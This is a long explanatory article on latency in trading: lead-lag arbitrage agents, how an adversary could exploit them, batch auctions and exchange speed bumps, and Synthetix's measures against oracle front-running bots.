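| Reaction delay of 0.5 s | 0.339 | 2 in 100 million | 0.039 | 27% |
| Waiting time of 10 s | 0.479 | 31% | 0.179 | 43% |

Hoffmann and colleagues left open how much a limit on trading frequency would reduce the statistical arbitrage. In this example, the limit never removes the average gain, but it can rule out the strategy for an agent that must also keep its risk low, another constraint they mention. An investor who tolerates at most a 5% chance of loss over 100 seconds would run the agent with no waiting time, but not with a ten-second wait.

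### Simulations and historical tests

Lamert, Auer and Wunderlich (2023), in *Discretization of continuous-time arbitrage strategies in financial markets with fractional Brownian motion*, studied what happens to a strict arbitrage when the trader can act only at intervals. Their prices do not involve a lag between two series. Each price follows fractional Brownian motion with H = 0.6, so that its next change has a correlation of about 0.15 with its last one. One strategy they tested, due to Shiryaev, holds shares in proportion to how far the price has risen above its starting value S₀, and sells short in proportion if the price has fallen below it. With continuous trading and no costs, the final profit is proportional to (S_T − S₀)²/S₀, which is never negative. With N trades at intervals, it is proportional to

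$$\frac{(S_T-S_0)^2-\sum_{n=1}^{N}(S_n-S_{n-1})^2}{S_0}$$

The trader adjusts the holding only after the price has moved, and the sum of squares measures the loss from this delay. The strategy loses money when this sum exceeds the square of the overall price move from start to finish.

Lamert and colleagues simulated 100,000 one-year price paths. Trading daily instead of continuously reduced the average profit from 144.7 to 109.4 (the units are arbitrary, since the trader can scale the positions) and raised the probability of loss from zero to 39%. A cost of 0.1% per trade lowered the average profit to 91.9 and raised the probability of loss to 46%. They also tested a strategy from Salopek, which buys the more expensive of two assets that started at the same price and shorts the cheaper one. It had a 37% chance of loss without costs and 47% with them.

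In these simulations, as in the lag-following example, spacing out the trades leaves an average profit but removes the guarantee. The chance of loss is far higher than 2 in 100 million because Shiryaev's strategy in effect makes one bet a year, that the price will end far from where it started, while the lag-following agent makes a hundred independent bets. More frequent trading brings Shiryaev's strategy closer to an arbitrage, but slowly. When H = 0.6, the average shortfall shrinks with the fifth root of the interval between trades, so halving the shortfall takes 32 times as many trades. This benefit reversed when Lamert and colleagues added a small minimum fee of 0.5 per trade. Daily trading then lost 17.3 on average, and trading less often did better.

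Historical tests of lag-following agents also show how much trading costs matter. In the simple model, Huth and Abergel's 60.3% accuracy for Total would correspond to a correlation of about 0.32. Their forecasts were right 63.6% of the time for the lens maker Essilor, a less heavily traded share. But the gap between Essilor's buying and selling prices was also wider, and after paying it the agent lost 0.0344% per trade, more than on Total. When Huth and Abergel tried to predict larger price moves that might cover the gap, the forecasts became less accurate and the median trade still lost money.

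Poutré, Dionne and Yergeau (2022), in *The Profitability of Lead-Lag Arbitrage at High-Frequency*, simulated a trader who exploits price lags between exchanges, and measured how reaction delays affect the trader's profit. They used six months of data from 2013 on large German companies whose shares traded on three exchanges, Xetra in Frankfurt and Chi-X and BATS in London. Prices on Chi-X moved a few milliseconds before prices on the other two exchanges. The simulated trader had a computer at Chi-X, and each message to or from Xetra took five milliseconds. When they included the delay on outgoing orders as well as on incoming prices, net profit at Xetra fell by 15–20%. At BATS, only one millisecond away, it rose by about 5%. Over a year the trader would have made more than 1.9 million euros.

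The profit depended on how the trader placed orders. A taker accepts an offer that someone else has posted and pays the gap between the buying and selling prices. A maker posts an offer and waits, which avoids that cost but risks finding no one to accept it. Poutré and colleagues' trader was mostly a maker. They also tested a hypothetical taker that could foresee every next move in the midpoint price. When it traded on every move of at least one tick, it lost 47 million euros over the six months, and only 0.5% of its trades made money. At this timescale, even perfect knowledge of the midpoint's next move is worth less than the cost of trading on it immediately.

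A test on recorded prices cannot show how other traders would have reacted to the agent, or what they might have done if they had known its rule.

### The agent as a target

Suppose an adversary knows the agent's rule. For simplicity, let the agent hold either nothing or 10,000 units of the lagger, buying after the leader rises and selling after it falls. Both prices have the same volatility, and the lagger trades at 100 dollars.

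The adversary buys enough of the leader to raise its price by 2 cents. With a correlation of 0.6, the agent expects the lagger to rise by 1.2 cents, so it buys 10,000 units of the lagger from the adversary at 100.01. The adversary then sells its holding of the leader, whose price drops back by 2 cents. The agent now expects the lagger to fall, so it sells the 10,000 units back to the adversary at 100.00. The agent has the same holdings as at the start but 100 dollars less. The adversary loses 40 dollars on its trades in the leader, because it buys as the price rises and sells as the price falls. Its net profit is therefore 60 dollars, and it can repeat the same trades.

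The agent's estimate of the correlation may have been accurate when the leader moved because of news that would soon affect the lagger too. The adversary's purchases contain no such news, so they give no reason to expect the lagger to move. But the agent sees only the price, so it can't tell whether news caused the leader's move.

This assumes that no real news arrives during the cycle and that the agent never learns from its losses. It also assumes that a push costs 40 dollars however often the adversary repeats it, and that nobody else offers the lagger at 100.00 while the adversary asks for 100.01, since the agent would then buy from them. The last assumption is more plausible in a market with few traders. If other agents follow the same rule, their buying may raise the lagger's price for a while, and the first buyers may even profit at the expense of the last.

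A waiting time limits how often the adversary can do this. If the agent must wait one second between trades, a cycle of one purchase and one sale takes two seconds, so the adversary completes 30 cycles and makes 1,800 dollars a minute. If the agent must wait 60 seconds, a cycle takes two minutes and the adversary makes 30 dollars a minute. The longer wait cuts the agent's losses by a factor of 60, which may be worth a lot to its owner. But the adversary still makes 60 dollars per cycle, and it would not lose money at any waiting time.

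The wait makes the adversary's profit less certain if the lagger also moves at random. After selling to the agent, the adversary owes 10,000 units until it can buy them back, and any price rise in the meantime costs it money. If the lagger's random price changes have a standard deviation of 1 cent over one second, the standard deviation of the adversary's profit per cycle is 100 dollars with a one-second wait and about 775 dollars with a 60-second wait. After 30 cycles, the chance that the adversary has lost money is about 1 in 2,000 with the short wait and about 1 in 3 with the long one. The scheme is therefore a statistical arbitrage against the agent, not a strict money pump. The waiting time affects it just as it affected the agent's own profit from the lag.

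The wait would achieve more if it also applied to the adversary, across both markets. After raising the leader's price, the adversary would have to wait before selling the lagger, and keep the leader's price up in the meantime. It could avoid the wait by trading the leader from a second account.

### Profiting when one market moves another

The adversary in this example sells to the agent at a price the adversary chooses. It could also profit if purchases of the leader raise the lagger's market price, either because agents like this one buy the lagger or because market makers raise their asking prices for it. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (Schneider and Lillo, 2016) calls this effect cross-impact and examines when it allows dynamic arbitrage, in which traders profit from the price moves that their own orders cause.

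In their model, a trade moves the prices of the traded asset and related ones, and these effects fade with time. They prove that when the effects start at a finite size, dynamic arbitrage is impossible only if cross-impact is symmetric, meaning that buying a given amount of the leader moves the lagger exactly as much as buying that amount of the lagger moves the leader.

Suppose that buying 1,000 units of the leader raises the lagger by 5 cents, while buying 1,000 units of the lagger raises the leader by only 1 cent, and that sales lower prices by the same amounts. A trader buys 1,000 units of the lagger, then 1,000 of the leader, then sells the lagger, then sells the leader. If the trades follow each other quickly, the effects have no time to fade, and each asset's response to its own purchase and sale cancels out. The trader gains 50 dollars on the lagger, because buying the leader raised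 its price by 5 cents before the sale. The trader loses 10 dollars on the leader, because selling the lagger lowered its price by 1 cent. The total profit is 40 dollars. If the two effects were equal, the gain and the loss would be too, and the profit would be zero.

A market in which traders watch one price to forecast another, but not the reverse, is likely to break this condition. Schneider and Lillo looked for violations among Italian government bonds on the electronic exchange MOT and found pairs with statistically significant differences between the two effects. But the profit from a simple strategy was smaller than the gap between buying and selling prices, so a trader who used only immediate orders could not exploit these differences. They add that a trader who also posts offers and waits may avoid much of that cost.

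A long enough pause between the four steps can turn the trader's average profit into a loss. The effect on the lagger fades before the trader can sell, and the leader's price falls back after the purchase, which makes the push more expensive. In the earlier example, waiting only slowed the adversary down, because the leader had to stay high just for the instant in which the agent reacted, however rarely the agent was free to trade.

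### Acting on an old signal or checking again

Whether a reaction delay protects the agent from the adversary depends on what the agent does at the end of it.

The first agent sends its order when it sees the leader rise and cannot change or cancel it. The order arrives half a second later, whatever happens in between. This delay makes the agent easier to exploit. The adversary only has to lift the leader long enough for the agent to notice, and can let it fall before the agent has bought anything. In that half second, the adversary can buy up any cheaper offers of the lagger and post its own. The delay also helps a rival who buys ahead of the agent after a genuine rise in the leader. On average, half of the predicted rise in the lagger will already have happened when the agent's order arrives.

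If the agent instead looks at the leader again after half a second, and buys only if the rise has lasted, a brief push no longer works. The adversary has to keep the leader's price up by buying from everyone willing to sell at the inflated price. Suppose this costs 10 dollars per second on top of the original 40. If the agent waits six seconds before its second look, the adversary spends 100 dollars to gain 100. With any longer delay, the adversary loses money. Unlike a longer waiting time, this delay can make the attack unprofitable.

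The adversary may find a cheaper way if it knows exactly when the agent will check the price a second time. It can raise the leader's price once, let it fall, and raise it again just before the second check. The two pushes cost 80 dollars, which still leaves a profit of 20 dollars. The agent can prevent this by checking at a random time or by watching the price throughout the delay.

Checking again also reduces the agent's profit. If it trusts only those moves of the leader that have lasted for at least d, it can predict the lagger only θ − d ahead, and its average gain is 0.479σ√(θ − d), the same as with a reaction delay of that length. Requiring moves to last half a second therefore removes 29% of its profit before costs, and requiring them to last a full second removes all of it. The agent in this example would need a six-second delay to be protected, but because it exploits a one-second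 lag, only delays shorter than one second leave it any profit. With such a delay, the adversary pays less than 10 dollars extra to hold up the leader's price. The agent would be safe only in a market where the leader trades so heavily that holding up its price for one second costs more than 60 dollars.

An agent that buys the lagger for another reason, and uses the leader only to time the purchase, has no such deadline. It can wait for minutes and check the leader as often as it likes.

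## Stock and futures exchanges: speed bumps and batch auctions

Some trading firms use computers that react to a price change within a few millionths of a second. When a leader's price moves, these firms trade the lagger against anyone whose posted offer is out of date. This is called latency arbitrage. Its usual victims are market makers, firms that post offers to buy and sell throughout the day and earn the gap between the two prices. Economists and exchanges have proposed two remedies that slow trading down. A speed bump holds some or all orders for a moment before the exchange acts on them. A batch auction collects orders over a short interval and matches them all at once.

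### The future in Chicago and the fund in New York

Much of the case for batch auctions comes from one pair of prices. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares a future on the S&P 500 index of American shares, which trades in Chicago, with SPY, a fund that holds the index's shares and trades in New York. The comparison uses detailed order records from both cities for 2005 to 2011.

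Over one-minute periods in 2011, changes in the prices of the fund and the future had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.69 over one second, 0.46 over 100 milliseconds, 0.10 over ten milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond. Each price changes only when somebody trades or alters an order on its own exchange, so the two need not move at the same instant. Distance explains part of the low correlation over short periods, since light takes about four milliseconds to travel between the cities. But the correlation over ten milliseconds reaches only 0.22 even with the Chicago clock shifted by eight or nine milliseconds, the shift that makes it strongest, so the fund's price does not simply follow the future's after a fixed lag.

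To find out what the lag was worth, Budish and colleagues simulated a simple trading rule. At each millisecond they compared the difference between the two prices with its recent average. An opportunity began when a trader could buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one at the posted prices and make a profit, assuming that the difference returned to its average. It ended when the difference was back to normal. They ignored opportunities shorter than four milliseconds, because no signal could have travelled between the cities in that time.

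The rule found about 800 opportunities a day, worth an average of 98 dollars and a median of 17 dollars. The future moved first in 89% of them. The gap closed soon afterwards in 99.99% of cases, so the trade was nearly riskless. Budish and colleagues estimated the total for this one pair at about 75 million dollars a year, after scaling up their figures to cover the other exchanges on which the fund trades. Their estimate includes the cost of opening the two positions but not of closing them. But a trader who posted some offers instead of accepting them all could have paid less than they assumed.

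Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of an arbitrage opportunity between Chicago and New York fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, as firms spent heavily on faster connections. Spread Networks laid a straighter cable between the two cities for an estimated 300 million dollars, which cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete. Yet the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points over the same period, apart from a rise during the 2008 financial crisis.

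Tick sizes may explain why. The future moves in steps of 0.25 points, and trading both assets at the posted offers usually cost 0.175 points. A single step in the future therefore left 0.075 points for whoever traded first, whether they took 97 milliseconds or 7. The total distance that the future's price travelled in a day accounted for 87% of the variation in the number of opportunities. Faster traders changed who collected the profit and how quickly, but their competition did not eliminate it.

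### Who pays for the race

Suppose a unit of the fund is worth $100.00 and a maker offers to sell 1,000 units at $100.01. The future's price jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.10. The maker sends a message to withdraw the offer, while nine rival firms send orders to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten firms are equally fast, the maker's message arrives first one time in ten. The other nine times, a rival buys the units and the maker loses $90.

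The maker in this example knows as much as its rivals and reacts as quickly, but it loses because there are more of them. To cover such losses, makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. They also offer smaller quantities, because a rival will take all of a stale offer. In Budish and colleagues' model, ordinary investors ultimately fund all of the firms' spending on speed by paying the wider gap. The firms would collectively be better off if none bought faster equipment, but a firm that stopped buying it alone would lose the races. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey from September 2026, still describes the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma.

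The microwave links between Chicago and New York serve only a few firms, and they sometimes fail. These failures slow the fastest traders, so they can be used to test how those traders' speed affects the cost of trading. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in their research review *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, describe a study by Shkilko and Sokolov which found that makers charged a smaller gap between buying and selling prices during the disruptions.

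Records of completed trades show only the winners of a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to accept or withdraw an offer. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), they found about one race per minute in each FTSE 100 share. These races made up about a fifth of trading. The average race was worth only about half a tick, according to Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses.

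Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost traders about 0.005% of the value they traded, and that eliminating them would lower the cost of trading against posted offers by 17%. They put the amount at stake in share markets worldwide at about 5 billion dollars a year. The worldwide figure is an extrapolation, but the count of races in London is direct evidence that firms compete for stale offers all day long.

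### How a batch auction works

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges stop trading continuously and hold auctions at fixed intervals, for example every tenth of a second. Between auctions, traders can send, change or withdraw orders, but they cannot see each other's new orders. Each order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. When the interval ends, the exchange combines all the orders and finds the price at which the quantity buyers want matches the quantity sellers offer. All trades happen at this price. If no buyer will pay what any seller asks, nobody trades, and the orders wait for the next auction.

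In the example above, suppose that the future jumps 40 milliseconds before the next auction. The maker has plenty of time to withdraw its offer, but even if it fails to, it loses little. All nine rivals want the 1,000 units, and they have to compete on price because arriving first no longer gives them an advantage. A firm that bids 100.02 will lose to one that bids 100.05, so the bids rise until they are close to 100.10. The auction price is then also close to 100.10, and the maker receives roughly what the units are worth, even though it had offered to sell at 100.01.

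Speed still helps when news arrives so close to an auction that only a fast firm can react in time. If the fast firm is one millisecond ahead and auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, it has an advantage only on news that arrives in one millisecond of every hundred. Its speed is worth a hundredth of what it would be worth in continuous trading, or a thousandth if auctions take place once per second.

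The interval has to be common to all traders to remove the advantage of being first. In Hayashi and Koike's theorem, each trader's waiting time starts from that trader's own last trade. If an exchange imposed such a wait, it would limit how often one firm could win, but the fastest of any rivals who had not traded in the last tenth of a second would still take the stale offer when the futures price jumped.

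Batch auctions do not remove the lag. If the fund's price could change only ten times a second, it would often trail a continuously traded future by more than it did in 2011. Batch auctions also do not protect a market maker from an agent that is the only one to have noticed a correlation. Such an agent has no rivals to outbid, so it can still buy the lagging asset close to the old price.

Economists also disagree about how long the interval should be. A longer interval gives makers more time to withdraw stale offers, but it makes investors wait, and more news can arrive before each auction. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange leads makers to widen their spreads only if news is frequent relative to ordinary investors' orders. It also cites later work by Budish and co-authors, which argues that established exchanges have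 not adopted batch auctions because they earn money by selling speed, which batch auctions would make nearly worthless.

### Delaying everyone or only takers

Speed bumps leave continuous trading in place, and their effect depends more on which orders they delay than on how long they delay them. If an exchange holds every message for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), a rival's purchase and a market maker's withdrawal of its quote both take effect 350 microseconds later, in the same order as before, so the same firm wins the race.

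IEX, an American share exchange, has a 350-microsecond delay, but it automatically adjusts the prices of pegged orders without that delay. When prices change elsewhere, IEX updates resting pegged orders while any order sent to exploit their old prices is still waiting. Aramian and Comerton-Forde therefore classify the IEX speed bump as asymmetric in practice, although people often describe it as applying to everyone. A maker who posts an ordinary offer on IEX has to send a message to withdraw it, and gets no such head start.

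Other exchanges delay takers and let makers act immediately. Suppose the fastest rival reacts to a change in the futures price in one millisecond and the maker needs three. Without a speed bump, the maker is two milliseconds too late. If the exchange holds takers' orders for three milliseconds, the rival's purchase takes effect after four, and the maker has already withdrawn its offer. The maker can therefore withdraw in time as long as it is less than three milliseconds slower than the fastest firm. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* describes a variant that delays everything except cancellations, so that a cancellation can overtake a purchase that arrived slightly earlier.

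Both versions lengthen the reaction delay of some traders but impose no waiting time.

| Exchange | Orders delayed | Length | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas NEO, Canada | Takers' orders | 3–9 milliseconds, random | March 2015 |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | All except large enough posted offers | 1–3 milliseconds, random | September 2015 |
| IEX, United States | All except automatic changes to pegged orders | 350 microseconds | June 2016 (as a regulated exchange) |
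| Eurex, Germany | Takers' orders | 1 or 3 milliseconds | June 2019 |

American regulators have been wary of delays that apply only to takers. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a 350-microsecond delay of this kind, which divided the industry, according to WatersTechnology's *Debate Rages on Over Chicago Stock Exchange's Speed Bump*. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not approve it. Greenwich Associates, a research firm, believes the main obstacle was a rule that protects the best posted prices in the country. The rule would have protected the exchange's offers even though its makers had extra time to withdraw them.

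### Kraken's Maker Protection

Cryptocurrency exchanges have fewer such constraints. The prediction market Polymarket has delayed orders that would trade immediately, and in autumn 2026 Kraken introduced a similar delay, called Maker Protection, on its derivatives exchange. It mainly covers perpetuals, which are futures without an expiry date. Kraken holds every order that would trade immediately for a fixed time, which differs between markets and cannot exceed 100 milliseconds. It never holds cancellations or "post-only" orders, which must wait in the order book rather than trade on arrival.

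When an order arrives, Kraken decides whether to hold it. A held order waits the full time even if the offer it was meant to accept disappears a moment later. Kraken releases held orders in the sequence they arrived.

If a trader tries to cancel a held order, Kraken still matches it as submitted and then cancels whatever is left. Without this rule, a taker could send an order on every weak signal, watch the market for up to 100 milliseconds, and withdraw the orders that had turned out badly. Exchanges usually prevent customers from trading with themselves, so a trader could also have placed an offer of their own in the path of a held order to make the exchange reject it. Kraken now cancels the trader's offer instead and lets the held order go through. Each customer can have at most 500 requests on hold at once, including those from subaccounts.

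An agent that follows a leader can ignore a brief, artificial push by checking the leader again after a delay. On Kraken, it would have to do this before sending its order, because it can't withdraw the order afterwards. The hold would then add to the delay. The agent's main protection is the price limit on its order. Even for a market order, which has no price limit, Kraken fixes the terms when the hold begins and improves them if the market has moved in the trader's favour.

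Maker Protection covered 59 markets at launch, and Kraken had added 112 more by 29 October 2026. It excludes the ten most liquid "linear" perpetuals because Kraken does not want to slow down active takers in its main markets. Li and colleagues found that, among Chinese futures, liquid contracts tend to lead and thinly traded ones tend to follow. If the same is true on Kraken, the delay applies mostly to contracts that lag, whose makers are most likely to have stale offers.

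### Profits and the time between trades

*A Truckload of Satoshis* (Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026), a study of Kraken and its larger competitor Binance, gives some idea of how quickly such opportunities disappear. It looks for traders who exchange one cryptocurrency for another through a third. Suppose that one bitcoin buys either 30 ether or 582,012 dogecoin. If each dogecoin sells for slightly more than 0.00005155 ether, buying dogecoin first yields more than 30 ether. Nemmi and colleagues call this one-way arbitrage. The trader has to make two separate trades, and the second price may change before the second trade.

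The exchanges' public data do not identify traders, so Nemmi and colleagues searched for pairs of trades less than two seconds apart in which the second trade spent almost exactly the quantity of the middle currency that the first had obtained. They compared the result of each pair, before fees, with the average price of a direct exchange during the preceding two seconds. On Binance, when both trades accepted posted offers, total gains exceeded total losses for every gap of up to 180 milliseconds between the trades. For longer gaps, losses were nearly always larger. When the first trade was a posted offer that someone else accepted, the cutoff was 325 milliseconds. Kraken had no clear cutoff, and many pairs with gaps of up to two seconds still made money.

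This pattern would be expected if delay destroys the profit, but no one imposed the gap between the trades. The slower pairs may include traders who lost a race for the second price and unrelated trades that happened to match in size. A speed bump would also affect traders differently from a longer gap between trades. If an exchange held both orders for 100 milliseconds, the gap between them would stay the same, but both would arrive 100 milliseconds after the trader spotted the opportunity.

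Competition on Binance reduced the profit per opportunity, whereas Budish and colleagues found that the race for speed between Chicago and New York left it unchanged. The typical gap for Binance sequences that began with a posted offer fell from 70–80 milliseconds in the early data to less than ten by 2023. The average gain before fees was 0.06% over the whole period, but only 0.038% in the second quarter of 2023, when the data end. After fees, a sequence of two accepted offers earned an average of four cents.

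### Objections to speed bumps

A delay on takers gives makers an advantage that they could abuse. Suppose that a buyer accepts an offer at 100.01 and the exchange holds the order for 100 milliseconds. If the asset's value rises in the meantime, the maker withdraws the offer and the buyer gets nothing. If the value falls to 99.95, the maker can leave the offer in place and sell at 100.01. So the buyer's order is more likely to go through when it has become a bad deal. Competition between makers limits the damage, since another maker can offer a lower price before the hold ends. But there may be no other maker in the thinly traded markets where Kraken applies its delay.

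Supporters reply that makers who lose less to fast traders will offer everyone better prices. Le Moign (2024) tested this in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, using French equity options, which traded in almost equal volumes on Eurex and its competitor Euronext. After Eurex began delaying takers' orders by three milliseconds in 2019, the gap between the best posted buy and sell prices on Eurex narrowed by 15.9% relative to Euronext. But trading volume fell by 5.1%, and the effective spread, which measures what traders paid, fell by only 0.6%, so much of the improvement was in offers that few people accepted.

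A speed bump might also just send fast traders to another exchange. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, they move to the exchange without a delay, where makers then charge more, and investors as a whole end up worse off. Le Moign found signs that fast traders had moved from Eurex to Euronext. Yet for options traded on both exchanges, the price gap narrowed on both, by 8.5% on Eurex and 7.2% on Euronext. This may be because the newcomers made Euronext more competitive. For options available only on Eurex, Le Moign found fewer fast traders but no better prices, which suggests that competition between the exchanges mattered at least as much as protecting makers.

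The evidence from other exchanges is mixed. Le Moign cites a study of TSX Alpha which found that the spread between buying and selling prices widened by 0.006% after the exchange introduced its random delay. A later study, reviewed by Aramian and Comerton-Forde, found a neutral or slightly positive effect on the Canadian market as a whole. TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither result isolates the effect of the delay. Zhu (2022) found that the IEX speed bump improved the American market overall, while a similar measure at NYSE American made little difference. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that longer delays on the betting exchange Betfair brought narrower spreads, larger offers and more trading.

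Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that speed bumps usually improve prices on the exchange that introduces them, but that their effect on the whole market is uncertain. IEX handled only about 2% of American share trading, too little to show what would happen if every exchange had a delay. The most drastic measure they discuss is at the European exchange Aquis, which since 2016 has banned firms that trade for their own profit from accepting posted offers, in effect giving them an infinite delay. The ban narrowed price gaps on Aquis by 11% and doubled the quantities on offer at the best European prices, apparently without harming other exchanges.

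Speed bumps also do less than batch auctions to discourage firms from investing in speed. In a laboratory experiment by Khapko and Zoican, described in the same review, participants spent 20% less on fast technology when only takers faced a delay, and no less when everyone did. If a maker doesn't withdraw a stale offer in time, the first taker through the speed bump still gets it, so takers can still profit from being faster than one another.

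## Synthetix: stale prices and a waiting period on a blockchain

Synthetix is a trading platform that began on the Ethereum blockchain. In its early years, users swapped synthetic assets, or synths, which are tokens that follow the price of something else. sUSD follows the dollar, sBTC follows bitcoin, and sETH follows ether, Ethereum's own currency. When a user swapped sUSD for sETH, Synthetix cancelled the sUSD and created the sETH at the last price posted by an oracle, a service that writes outside prices to the blockchain. The user didn't need to find a seller, and the price stayed the same however much they bought. Stakers backed the synths by depositing Synthetix's SNX token. Each staker owed a share of the value of all synths, so a trader's profit added to the stakers' debt.

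Every price update was a transaction that cost money, so the oracle could not report each small movement. The posted price was a delayed but nearly exact copy of the price on ordinary exchanges. Hayashi and Koike's theorem does not cover such a perfect correlation. Suppose ether rises from 100 to 103 dollars on the exchanges while Synthetix still posts 100. A trader swaps 100 sUSD for sETH, pays a fee of 0.3% and receives 0.997 sETH. Once the oracle posts 103, the trader swaps back, pays the fee again and has made 2.38 dollars.

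According to Synthetix's own history of the problem, a new developer asked about this risk in February 2019, and the founder laughed. The team expected frequent updates to keep the profits too small and uncertain to matter. Traders also had little to gain at first, because few people would buy their synths when they wanted to cash out. That changed in mid-2019, when a large pool for exchanging sETH and ether opened, and bots arrived soon afterwards.

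Some bots read the next price directly from Ethereum's mempool, the public queue where transactions wait before they take effect. Transactions that offer a higher fee usually go first, so a bot that saw a price update in the queue could offer a higher fee and trade just ahead of it. Other bots watched the exchanges and guessed what the oracle would post next, which Synthetix calls soft front-running. These bots often lost money when the price turned against them.

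### A trap for bots

The best-known bot belonged to someone who used the name Onyx. It looked in the mempool for the largest pending price change and traded ahead of it. In the summer of 2019, it also traded on a faulty price for the Korean won and ended up with 37 million sETH, far more than the stakers' deposits could cover, according to Synthetix's *Addressing Claims of Deleted Balances*. The company froze the system and paid Onyx about $40,000 in ether to reverse the trade, after which Onyx went back to front-running.

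Synthetix's *SIP-6* (2019), one of the numbered improvement proposals by which the platform changes its rules, penalized bots that tried to trade ahead of a price update. When the oracle detected such a bot, it sent two transactions. The first raised Synthetix's charge for a swap to 99%, and it offered a higher transaction fee than the bot's so that it took effect before the bot's order. The second restored the normal charge, and it offered a lower fee so that it took effect afterward. The bot's order therefore lost 99% of its value.

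To be more certain that the other account was a bot, the oracle could sharply raise the fee it offered for its own update and check whether the account immediately did the same. An ordinary trader would have no reason to. The bot had profited by outbidding the oracle, but doing so now identified it and let the oracle place the bot's order where the 99% charge would apply.

Synthetix wanted a penalty because its earlier measures had only reduced the bots' profits. A bot that at worst makes nothing may as well keep trying. Suppose a bot risks 10,000 dollars to make 100 each time, and loses 9,900 dollars if the trap catches it. The bot then makes money on average only if it is caught less than once in a hundred attempts.

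The trap caught Onyx's bot, but Onyx soon returned with a version that checked for the raised charge. The oracle then trapped the new bot in one synth and took its funds using a function meant for converting balances. As far as Synthetix could tell, Onyx gave up after that. The 99% charge could also hit an honest trader whose order landed in the same block, the batch of transactions the blockchain processes together. A revised trap therefore marked a single transaction and destroyed only what that transaction had traded.

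The Defiant's *Ether is Rallying for the Right Reasons, Synthetix Slashed Trader's Wallet* reported the objection that a company able to do this had too much control over its users' money. The trap also did not prevent soft front-running, because a bot that trades before the oracle sends an update does not need to outbid that update.

### Halting trade and capping fees

Other bots adapted to the trap within about two weeks. Synthetix's *SIP-7* (2019) therefore stopped all trading whenever the oracle was about to change a price. The oracle sent an order to halt trading, then the new price, and reopened trading once the price had taken effect. Any swap that arrived during the halt failed, and the user had to resend it.

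But the order to halt also had to go through the blockchain, which took from a few seconds to more than a minute, and the price update had to wait for it. Synthetix's *SIP-12* (2019) acknowledges that the halts could therefore make posted prices staler and allow a different kind of front-running.

SIP-12 replaced the halts with a cap on the transaction fee that a trader could offer. Ethereum users quote these fees in gwei, or billionths of an ether, per unit of computation. In the proposal's example, a bot detects that ether has moved by more than 0.3% and sends a swap at the cap of 15 gwei. The oracle sends its update at 18.75 gwei, 25% above the cap, so the update goes first and the bot trades at the new price.

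This works if the two transactions are in the queue together. If the bot notices the price change before the oracle does and the network is not busy, its swap may be complete before the oracle sends anything. The cap also blocked honest users who offered too much just after it had been lowered.

### Repricing the trade

In January 2020, Synthetix proposed to let front-runners trade and correct the price afterwards. Under Synthetix's *SIP-37* (2020), every swap starts a waiting period, originally three minutes. Until it ends, the user cannot swap or transfer the synth they have just bought. Synthetix then works out what the swap would have brought at the prices posted at the end of the period, and the user owes the difference:

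$$\text{amount owed}=A\,(1-f)\left(\frac{s}{d}-\frac{s'}{d'}\right)$$

A is the amount swapped and f is the fee. The posted prices at the time of the swap are s for the synth sold and d for the synth bought, and s′ and d′ are their prices at the end of the waiting period. If the result is negative, Synthetix pays the user.

Suppose a trader swaps 100 sUSD for 0.997 sETH at a posted price of 100, knowing that ether already costs 103 elsewhere. A minute later the oracle posts 103, and the price stays there. When the three-minute waiting period ends, the trader owes 100 × 0.997 × (1/100 − 1/103), or 0.029 sETH, and is left with 0.968 sETH, worth 99.70 dollars. If the price had fallen to 95 instead, the trader would have received a rebate of 0.052 sETH and would hold 1.049 sETH, also worth 99.70 dollars.

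The result is the same because the old price no longer matters. The trader ends up with 99.70/d′ units of sETH, each worth d′. A front-runner gains nothing from knowing the oracle's next price in advance if the oracle posts it within the waiting period, and loses about 60 cents after paying the fee again to swap back.

A waiting period alone would add risk but leave the trader's average profit unchanged, as it does for the lag-following agent. If Synthetix had made the trader hold the sETH for three minutes but let the original price stand, the trader would still have made 2.38 dollars on average. The only risk would have been a further move in ether's price during the wait. If ether's daily volatility is 5%, the standard deviation of its price change over three minutes is about 0.23%, so a loss would have been extremely unlikely. Even if the trader had foreseen a rise of only 1%, the average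 profit would have been 39 cents and the chance of a loss about 4%.

Repricing takes back every gain made during the waiting period, including an honest trader's lucky one, and refunds every loss. Unlike the trap, it does not require anyone to decide who is a front-runner. In effect, all users place their orders without knowing the price they will get.

### How long to wait

Repricing removes the whole gain only if the oracle has caught up by the end of the waiting period, so Synthetix had to keep adjusting the period as the lag changed. In March 2020 the network became so congested that Synthetix's *SCCP-16* (2020) temporarily raised the waiting period to an hour. In August, Synthetix's *SCCP-40* (2020) set it to ten minutes, mainly because the cost of price updates was draining the project's treasury. A longer waiting period let the oracle post prices less often without giving front-runners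 an opportunity, although the posted prices were then staler.

At the end of that month, Synthetix moved its remaining prices to Chainlink, an independent network of oracles that would respond to smaller price changes. Synthetix's *SCCP-43* (2020) cut the wait to five minutes. In November, Synthetix's *SCCP-57* (2020) brought it back to three, after monitoring suggested that Chainlink's updates would arrive in time.

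The three-minute waiting period was not always long enough. By 24 December, with transaction fees high again, Chainlink was taking about eight minutes to fully reflect a large price swing. Suppose that ether jumps from 100 to 103 dollars, but the oracle has reached only 101 when the three minutes end. Synthetix reprices the trade at 101, and the trader still makes 1.37 dollars from the rest of the rise after both fees. Synthetix's *SCCP-68* (2020) raised the waiting period to six minutes, which was still shorter than the lag, and described the change as a stopgap.

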